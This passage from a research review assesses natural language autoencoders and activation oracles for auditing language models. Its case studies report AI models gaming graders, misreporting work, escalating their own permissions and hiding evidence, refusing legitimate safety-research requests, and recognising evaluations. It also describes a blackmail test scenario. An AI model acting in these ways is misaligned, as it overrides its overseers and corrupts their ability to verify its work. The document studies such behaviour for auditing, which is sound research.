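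Opus also rated the claims' accuracy, so some of the improvement could come from the AV learning to write claims that Opus rates highly. The descriptions became only slightly vaguer, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the vagueness scale that Bazzani and Mossing used.

The descriptions became much vaguer in an earlier experiment, in which the penalty for false claims applied throughout training. The ordinary NLA had named the wrong universities for a Korean language event. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting".

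A penalty for false details encourages the AV to be vague. Suppose a correct detail scores one point, a false one loses one point and a vague statement scores zero. If 24% of details are correct, a detail scores 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52 points on average, so the AV scores higher by leaving it out. A short phase of training gives the AV less time to learn to do this.

A vague description can be the right one. If the activation doesn't contain the university's name, the AV should write nothing more specific than "a university". The risk is that the AV will also stop reporting details it could have read correctly. Separately, Lek and colleagues expect that checking claims against the source text during training will bias descriptions away from what the activations alone can provide. Their own Flow-NLA uses no such check.

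### Vague and invented answers from oracles

Oracles also trade accuracy against detail. Jakkli and colleagues put 77 questions to the released oracle for Qwen3-32B about the model's reasoning on 33 problems, in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. With only 77 answers, the true rate could easily be 40% or 60%, but it is clearly high.

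More specific answers were often wrong. When the model was counting the ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer referred to arranging letters, which is the right kind of mathematics, and then to the letters of BANANA, which had nothing to do with the problem. Like many NLA descriptions, the answer got the subject roughly right but included invented details.

A test that counts errors can miss confabulation when answers are vague. When *Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced questions that led to more specific answers, hallucination at first appeared to get worse, which the paper attributes to the oracle making more claims that could be wrong. With the other improvements, the score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. This score averages four tests, including whether the oracle identifies the right subject and predicts a hidden number, so it isn't the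 percentage of claims that were true.

Two of the changes seem particularly helpful. Doubling the injection strength raised the score for avoiding hallucination from 79% to 85%. Giving activations from more tokens to the oracle also reduced hallucination, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. The extra activations may contain information the oracle was missing.

### How much confidence to place in an answer

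An oracle would be more useful if it showed which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how far to trust each answer. The experiments used four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models of 8B to 27B parameters, and models trained to hide one of 20 secret words. Each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle.

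They measured whether confidence matched accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) · |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Gemma 2 9B oracle gave its confidence as 100 almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, so its ECE was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. If it had always reported 21.7%, its ECE would have been zero, but those scores wouldn't have helped anyone pick out the correct answers. The researchers therefore also reported the AUC for separating correct answers from wrong ones.

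| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

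The ranges cover the four oracles, and the sampled answers were drawn at a temperature of 1. The confidence an oracle writes down is useless for judging whether its answer is correct. For the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, the number was higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones. The probability the oracles assign to the label "very high" is a much better guide, so they do contain some information about their own uncertainty.

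Scoring every candidate word works best, and it also makes the answers more accurate. When an oracle answers freely, almost all of its wrong answers contain none of the 20 candidate words and instead give something like "secret" or "password". In 32% to 48% of these cases, the highest-scoring candidate was the correct word. A vague or irrelevant answer is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks the information.

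But this method needs a list of possible answers and always picks one of them. It would suit an auditor who wants to know which of several known behaviours a model has. If the model has a hidden goal that nobody has thought of, the auditor would have to use the answer's probability or agreement among samples instead.

### Keeping only consistent answers

The filter that Bauer and colleagues applied to their secret-word test, which kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, gave up many correct answers to reach 94.3% accuracy. For 1,000 questions, the trade-off looks roughly like this:

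| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 466 | 534 | 1,000 |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 183 | 11 | 194 |

The filter removes about 98% of the wrong answers, but it also removes about 61% of the correct ones. This is acceptable for an auditor who can ask similar questions about hundreds of activations and needs only a few reliable answers. The filter works poorly when an auditor is interested in a single moment, such as the token where a model decided to delete a file, because it leaves no answer four times out of five.

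The filter is strict because it requires agreement among eight samples. If an oracle has a 90% chance of giving a certain word each time, that word passes 93% of the time. At 70% it passes 38% of the time, and at 50% about 5%. These rates are the same whether the word is right or wrong, so the filter works only to the extent that the oracle's mistakes are less consistent than its correct answers.

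Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. For the Gemma 2 9B oracle, Torrielli and colleagues found an ECE of 0.61 at temperature 0.3 and 0.05 at temperature 1.5, though accuracy was almost the same at both. At the lower temperature, the oracle mostly gave the same answer each time, so agreement was high even when the answer was wrong. An auditor who applies the eight-out-of-ten rule to another oracle or temperature can't assume that 94% of the remaining answers will be correct.

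Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature for the others. Other adjustments transferred less well. When they fitted a correction to the answer word's probability on Qwen3-8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 if the same secret words appeared in the fitting and test data, but 0.13 if the test words were new. An auditor looking for an unknown secret is also dealing with a new word, and the secret may not be a single word.

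### Claims about what the model is thinking

The error rates for NLAs cover claims about the input text. The judge that Lek and colleagues used for source support doesn't assess claims about hidden computation, and neither does the one that Bazzani and Mossing used. Yet an auditor reads a description mainly for claims such as "the model suspects a test", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of confabulation doesn't cover such claims.

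It isn't clear whether claims about the model's motives or suspicions are more or less reliable than claims about the text. An AV that produces a false quotation could just as easily produce a false motive, and no judge will have corrected it. But the claim that a model suspects it is being tested is fairly broad, and broad claims about the text were the most accurate. The secret-word tests check something about the target model, but naming a planted word is much simpler than describing a motive.

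Independent evidence helps, but it may not confirm the wording of a claim. Šekrst and Geld make this point about Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments on evaluation awareness, which included making test prompts more realistic and comparing how often descriptions referred to testing. Šekrst and Geld accept that the results are evidence of some internal state, but argue that the AV's description of it remains unchecked. For example, the state could be a belief that the conversation is a test, or just recognition of a format that tests often use.

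## Tests of whether the outputs explain or predict behaviour

A model can represent something that has no effect on what it does. Suppose an NLA correctly shows that a model writing code represents the user as impatient. The model might still have written the same code for a patient user. To find out whether the representation matters, researchers can change it and see whether the model acts differently, or check whether knowing about it helps someone predict what the model will do.

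### Steering with an edited description

An NLA's reconstructor can turn any text into a vector, including text that a researcher has altered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a description z, edit it to get z′, and steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions:

Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Most of the text in z and z′ is the same, so Δ should mainly reflect the edit. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

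Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the couplet about the carrot. In the description of the newline after "grab it", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then steered Claude Opus 4.6 at that one token. When α was at least 0.5, the second line never ended in "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". They count roughly half of the attempts as successes. Some of the others were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

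They also tried replacing the whole activation with the one the AR produced from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier researchers had located the planning.

The experiment shows that a direction built from edited words can change how the line ends. It is weaker evidence that Opus had planned a rhyme and that the edit changed the plan. The edited description repeated the word "mouse", so steering may just have made that word more likely, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so Opus seems to have stopped rhyming instead of planning a new rhyme.

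Their second case avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions of the token at the end of the line of code mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in five of these descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and all of its answers were still numbers.

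Here the edit changed only what happens to even numbers, so it couldn't have worked just by making a word in the answer more likely. This is fairly good evidence that the direction affected how Opus treated the incentive. But the setup is fragile, since the size of the reward strongly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

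Neither case shows that the AV described the activation accurately. A researcher could write "even numbers are rewarded" and "even numbers are penalized" without looking at any activation, and the AR would turn both sentences into vectors. If the difference between those vectors steered the model just as well, the experiment would show only that the AR can turn words into useful directions.

### Steering a model away from doubt

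A larger test has the same gap. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained an NLA for a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, which often interrupts its solutions with paragraphs that begin "Wait". Vitenko took 200 correct solutions and chose two paragraph breaks in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a "Wait". The last part of each NLA description predicts the text that comes next. Vitenko replaced this part with a stock prediction, either that the model would double-check its work or that it would continue with the next step. Vitenko then inserted the resulting vector, a quarter as long as the activation, once, at that break.

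| Added at the paragraph break | Model expresses doubt next, at ordinary breaks | Model expresses doubt next, at breaks before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting a double-check | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit had the effect expected from its wording, and the random vector had little effect. Vitenko then averaged the "next step" edits from 35 points in a single solution and added the result at paragraph breaks throughout new solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this made the output 45.8% shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 7 points. The single "double-check" edits had worked, but a direction built from them did not add doubts over whole solutions.

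The NLA was not very accurate on this kind of text. Its FVE on reasoning was only 0.30, and one of its descriptions quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. An edit can therefore steer a model even when the description is partly invented and the reconstruction is poor. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested whether hand-written text would work without a description from the AV. Conversely, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that reconstructing activations better does not necessarily reconstruct behaviour better.

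Vitenko's unedited descriptions sometimes predicted what the model was about to do. In 289 solutions, 43.6% of descriptions taken just before a "Wait" paragraph contained the word "Wait", compared with 1.7% of those taken before an ordinary paragraph. But Qwen tended to start checking once it had an answer, so someone reading the solution could probably have predicted many of the "Wait" paragraphs too.

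### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a method for measuring what a tool adds for someone who can already read the transcript. All four authors had helped develop activation oracles, NLAs or both.

CHIVE looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first parameter, rounds down and adds the second. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9.

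1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour, here the wrong range.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, and the target answers each new version another 30 times. When the parameters were called "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1.
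4. Another judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation, which is that the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma.

Karvonen and colleagues score claims using only the measured effects of the edits, because the explanation itself could still be wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The claim that the renaming matters counts as true by a wide margin. The same claim about removing the rest of the script would count as false, because Gemma still got the range wrong 93% of the time, compared with 87% originally.

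A predictor model then reads the original transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also make up to five calls to an oracle, an NLA or an SAE. It can't edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
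|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA than without it. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on a larger set of 4,433 Gemma claims that had not gone through the quality filters. When the number of tool calls and token positions varied, Opus's AUC ranged from 0.012 lower to 0.004 higher than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token, which didn't help either.

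### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use what the tools returned. For the randomNum error, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA description included "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor identify the names as the cause. But other outputs misled it. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool that looks up a Twitch streamer's goals, and the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", copied from the default setting of another tool in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

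The descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a language model checked the descriptions that the predictor had read. It found a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour for only three of these claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the transcript raised this to 1.2%.

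Weaker clues were more common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found at least one description supporting the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding this information to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUC by only 0.001, so the clues mostly repeated what the predictor could already work out from the transcript.

Reading NLA descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did. One likely reason is that Opus took the absence of a stated cause as evidence that there wasn't one. In one case, Gemma wrote about an actor's secret charity work because the prompt said the actor "gave the crew more than expected". The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and Opus wrongly concluded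 that the word didn't matter.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest several explanations for the missing connections. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or circuits. Current tools may also fail to report information that is present, or the predictors may need better instructions. The second explanation is plausible for NLAs because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a description can identify an activation without explaining it.

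### How far the result reaches

In auditing games, a hidden word or motive often stands out because nothing in the prompt explains it. CHIVE is harder in this respect because the cause is already in the prompt, and the task is to identify which of many ordinary features matters. This difference helps explain why tools can do well in auditing games and add nothing on CHIVE.

Karvonen and colleagues describe CHIVE as a proxy, because anyone who can sample from the model could make the edits and observe their effects instead of predicting them. Interpretability tools are most useful where no such check exists. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are also simple, such as a coding mistake, whereas auditors may be interested in a model that writes code to fool a grader. More sophisticated behaviours might be represented more clearly. The highest possible score is unknown, since some effects may be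 impossible to predict without running the experiment.

Auditors also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour, but these claims tend to matter because of what they imply about causes. For example, "the model viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would not have gone ahead had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence", which seems right because the tools failed in the cases where someone could check.

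*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* is more optimistic, though it studies only one setting and one kind of intervention. It argues that activations can complement a model's written reasoning by identifying which internal representations carry the effect of an intervention. The two positions are compatible because CHIVE doesn't allow a predictor to intervene, and tracing an effect that has already occurred is a different task from predicting it.

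People often defend NLAs as a source of explanations for researchers to test, even if NLAs can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues examined this with four case studies from the original NLA paper, including the planned rhyme. They gave descriptions of the four behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predate the paper, and asked for the five likeliest causes. For every behaviour, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. Still, the test suggests that researchers could start by asking a language model for hypotheses, which takes little effort. An NLA may be more useful for searching many transcripts for something nobody has noticed yet.

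CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 on new cases. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that a model could use private knowledge of itself. Li, Guo and colleagues had found that the same two models did have an advantage in predicting themselves, on the narrower question of how a hint affects an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Broader questions may require more training data before the advantage appears.

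### Reasoning that never reaches the page

When a model has to answer a maths problem immediately, it does any working inside a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers to produce one token. The transcript shows none of the steps, so a reader model that revealed them would provide new information.

An experiment in June 2026 tested this on about 900 competition problems, most of them from US middle-school contests. The target models received ten solved examples and then the problem, stated five times because repetition helps slightly. The experimenters took the activation at the last token before the answer and gave it to the NLAs released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each description on whether it revealed the method, the intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

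One of the best descriptions came from a problem asking for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The calculation is

(9 − (−5)) / (6 − (−1)) = 14/7 = 2

Gemma answered 2, and the description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer, along with some irrelevant material. Few other descriptions were this coherent. The right answer often appeared among several numbers, with nothing to mark it as the answer. Gemma got 763 of the problems wrong, and only two of the descriptions for those problems showed its mistake reasonably clearly.

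Part of the difficulty is that Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so there may have been little reasoning to find on the rest. The answer may also have formed after the layer that the NLA reads. With limited data, a linear probe on Gemma's last layer predicted the first token of the answer about 80% of the time, but one on the NLA's layer did no better than always guessing "1".

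The AV may produce even the good descriptions by recovering a rough idea of the problem and the likely answer, then making up a method that connects them. This would also explain why descriptions of correct answers are more coherent, since it is easier to invent a sensible method for a right answer than for a wrong one. The experimenters could not rule this out, because the real descriptions did not lead to better reconstructions than made-up ones reasonably could. However, the descriptions often garbled the details of the problem, and it is hard to see how an AV that had lost the numbers could calculate 14/7, though it may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

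Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test. Qwen3-8B had to answer 4,913 problems without writing out its working, and the NLA wrote five descriptions for each problem. A judge who could see the problem and the answer decided whether any of the descriptions contained a plausible method. A method the NLA had invented would also pass if it suited the problem, so the test doesn't settle the question.

Steering initially seemed to offer better evidence. In one problem, Gemma had to find the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. The description of its activations mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest. When the experimenters edited the description to refer to powers of two and steered with the difference,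 Gemma answered correctly.

They then repeated this on 65 problems whose descriptions contained something that looked like a mistake. Steering with the vector for the same problem corrected 11 answers, and steering with the vector for another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to correct the answer, regardless of the edit's content. A vector from another problem is a more demanding control than a vector of random numbers, and would be worth trying on the reward experiment. The Carmichael mistake was also easy to guess, since Opus 4.7 identified it from only the problem and the wrong answer.

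The experimenters also tried the released oracle for Qwen3-8B. When given activations from the problem text, it wrote its own solution, even for problems that the target got wrong. They therefore had the target write a string of x's before answering and gave the oracle only the activations from the x's. The oracle's answers were less noisy than the NLA descriptions and scored somewhat better. However, it often gave a fluent solution to a different problem, sometimes one with the same answer, and the graders wrongly accepted some of these solutions.

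### Whether a hint changed the answer

If a model agrees with a user's false claim, an auditor would want to know whether it was flattering the user or was mistaken. Researchers have studied a simple version of this question by planting hints. In the original NLA paper's test, a symbol marked one option in each of about 30 multiple-choice questions, and the NLA's descriptions had to reveal whether the marked options were correct. Whether they were correct is a fact about the text, so a description could pass the test without revealing whether the marks had influenced the model.

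Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA's descriptions reveal when a marked option has influenced a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus then read the NLA's description of the last mark and, with 48 labelled descriptions as examples, estimated the probability that Qwen had been influenced.

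The improved NLAs scored no better on this test, and training beyond the first 100 iterations didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing cite the CHIVE results as a reason to think the activations may lack the information. The position may also matter, because Qwen has not yet begun its answer when it reads the last mark.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood found that at least some of this information is present. Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model survey questions, once normally and once with pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. An answer counted as swayed if it changed to the option the pressure favoured. Sood used an NLA to describe the activation at the last token of the prompt, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the swayed cases from the words in the descriptions.

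The descriptions revealed the model's answer almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98. They also revealed which option the pressure favoured, with AUCs of at least 0.81 where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at revealing whether the pressure had worked.

| Kind of pressure | AUC from the description | AUC from the answer alone | AUC from a linear probe on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
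| A person states a preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Most people chose this option | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

For this question, the description was no more useful than the answer the model then gave. The probe did better, especially on the second kind of pressure, so the activations contained relevant information that the descriptions left out. However, the model may not have represented having been swayed, because a probe that detected only that the model was undecided on some questions could also predict which answers would change.

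On another dataset, in which users stated opinions before asking about them, the descriptions did much better, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92. Sood attributes this to the dataset having only 32 distinct claims, which makes the cases similar to one another. An NLA might still reveal influence in some settings.

To test whether training rewards an AV for reporting influence, Sood added a sentence to 200 descriptions from this second dataset, stating either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it hadn't. The AR's reconstructions were no better with the true sentence than with the false one, and were worse with either than with an unrelated sentence. This is consistent with the reconstruction objective not rewarding such statements. But these descriptions already predicted influence well, so the true sentence may have added little new information.

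Sood had planned to use a language model as the judge but first tested it by planting a unique word in every description of a swayed case, so that detecting the word would be enough for a perfect score. The judge scored 43% on the Qwen descriptions and 70.5% on the Gemma ones, so Sood used the classifier instead. When a judge finds no evidence of influence, it may therefore have missed evidence that was there. The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's test had labelled examples to learn from, which may have helped, but planting a word would be an easy way to check.

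## Case studies from audits of production models

When a new model behaves oddly before its release, auditors don't know the cause in advance, because nobody planted it. They have to look for other evidence that supports what a reader model wrote.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's pre-release tests of the model, contains two detailed cases. Anthropic called the reader model an activation oracle, but it wrote a 256-token description of each activation rather than answering questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later described both cases as uses of NLAs.

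### English prompts and Russian replies

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. One prompt, in the voice of a distressed user, began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka".

The descriptions mentioned Russian before the text reached "vodka", an obvious hint of Russia. At "next", the reader model wrote that the text "opens with Russian", and at "sitting" it described broken English that was probably a translation from Russian. The activations at those two words can't depend on "vodka", because it comes later. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next", and the audited model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

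The researchers then took five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, and searched the descriptions for the names of languages. The language of the reply came up persistently, starting well before the model began to reply, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. The reader model was therefore probably not naming languages at random.

The signal often appeared before any plausible clue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found training data like this. A model trained on such examples would do better if it could tell from slight traces of translation which language the reply would be in.

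The training data is the best check in any of these cases, because it doesn't depend on reading activations. Even the wording of the description at "sitting" fits the training data, since the prompts in the faulty examples were translations. The researchers' claim that the model had formed a belief about the user's native language is less certain, because the model may only have expected Russian text to follow. Removing the faulty examples and retraining the model would show whether they caused the behaviour.

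Someone who knew only that a model was answering English prompts in Russian might also have suspected a translation problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the NLA helped by showing how early the model represented the user as Russian, and that it is hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to the same observation. That seems right, although an auditor who already suspected a translation problem could have asked an oracle about it.

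In a related case, Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised a wrong answer from its training data, and they used NLA descriptions to check this.

### A tool result that the model changed

Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported surprising tool outputs. In the example the researchers studied, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its system prompt presented tool outputs as hidden from the user, but also included an instruction to report them accurately.

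SAE features for bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the model might have been lying. But the NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception only after the model had given the false report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy afterwards and hadn't planned to deceive.

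To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result, while a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem, before the model had called the tool. Both contributed to the answer, but the 91 feature contributed more.

The graph is good evidence of where the number came from. The claim that Opus did not plan to deceive anyone also depends on deception being absent from the earlier descriptions, and descriptions leave out a lot. The later descriptions also contain an error. Just after "491", the reader model wrote that the assistant was giving "a subtly wrong answer", but 491 is the right answer to the problem, and only the report of what the tool had returned was false.

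Anthropic also had the model write the user's next message, and got replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model recognised its report as false. But users question correct results too, so it would help to know how often the model writes such replies when the tool does return 491.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the case as an example of using an NLA to suggest a hypothesis and a more resource-intensive method to test it. The system card gives the steps in a different order. SAE features first raised the suspicion of deception, the attribution graph supplied the innocent explanation, and researchers then used the descriptions mainly to study what happened after the false report. The methods agree in both accounts, but it isn't clear that the NLA led the researchers to the answer.

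### Reasoning about a grader

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a case where the model seemed to be thinking about how to fool a grader. The instructions for a training task ruled out macros, Python and scripts. Mythos Preview used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set an unused variable called No_macro_used to True.

The model's written reasoning never mentioned a grader. But the NLA's descriptions of the tokens in that line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "compliance marker", and descriptions elsewhere contained speculation about which file restrictions the grader would check.

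A person reading the script could also conclude that the variable was there to fool a checker, since it has no other purpose. The AV might have recovered the variable's name and inferred the same purpose from it. This explains the guesses about what the grader checks less well, but NLAs often invent that kind of detail.

In another task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. Just after the deletion, the descriptions mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. About 10% of the tokens in the transcript had descriptions that referred to a grader.

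Anthropic could partly check the NLA's descriptions against SAE features. A feature for knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the file, but no feature indicated that the model was thinking about a grader. Anthropic was still inclined to trust the NLA because its descriptions mentioned grading at so many tokens, and suggested that the SAE might have been too small to learn such a feature.

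Repetition is weaker evidence here than it was for claims about the source text, because the system prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. An AV that had recovered this statement could mention grading repeatedly. Anthropic also did not test whether the reasoning about graders affected the model's behavior. In the odd-number experiment described earlier, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions changed Opus 4.6's answers, and a similar test might have worked here.

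Bazzani and Mossing report a later case in which researchers applied NLAs to Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found that it appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The AV therefore couldn't have copied the idea from the prompt, but it could have inferred a grader from the style of the task, since training tasks often look artificial.

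Bazzani and Mossing also describe an early version of Mythos Preview that found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection and said parts of the exploit were deliberately made to look harmless. The actions are visible in the transcript, so the descriptions mainly add a claim about the motive, which is what an auditor most wants to know but also the hardest part to check.

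### When the reader model knows the story too

Another example from the Opus 4.6 system card shows how a production case can mislead. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted a model to play down concerns about animal welfare. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes referred to the company's instructions when given a prompt that had the same format but didn't contain them.

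This was much rarer in the final model. But when the researchers applied the reader model to an ordinary reply, it still wrote descriptions such as "told to operate as a Jones Food Company assistant" and often mentioned December 2024, the month the experiment was published. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 still connected the prompt with the experiment without saying so.

Another possible explanation is that the activation contained only the unusual format of the prompt, and the reader model added the company and the date. Anthropic had made the reader model from an early version of Opus 4.6, and an early version had produced the false references to Jones Foods. Reading the same prompt's activations in a model that had never seen the experiment would help to distinguish between these explanations.

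The same audit looked at why Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with safety research. One user asked for software that would disguise test prompts so that models couldn't recognise them. Opus refused. One reason it gave was that the software would undermine safety evaluations, even though its purpose was to improve them. The researchers wondered whether Opus gave this reason to hide its real one.

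SAE features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's request, before Opus began to reply, and the descriptions referred to a harmful request that called for a refusal. Both suggest that Opus really did treat the request as harmful. However, one description mentioned "malware/backdoor code", which the user hadn't asked for. As in the tests on ordinary text, the descriptions were more reliable about the theme than about the details.

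### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so developers can miss this if they only look for statements such as "this is probably a test". The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked the models directly, Opus 4.6 recognised a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

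Those answers don't show what Opus was representing during the original interaction, because the question could have prompted it to look for clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used an NLA. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail. In one transcript, it never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

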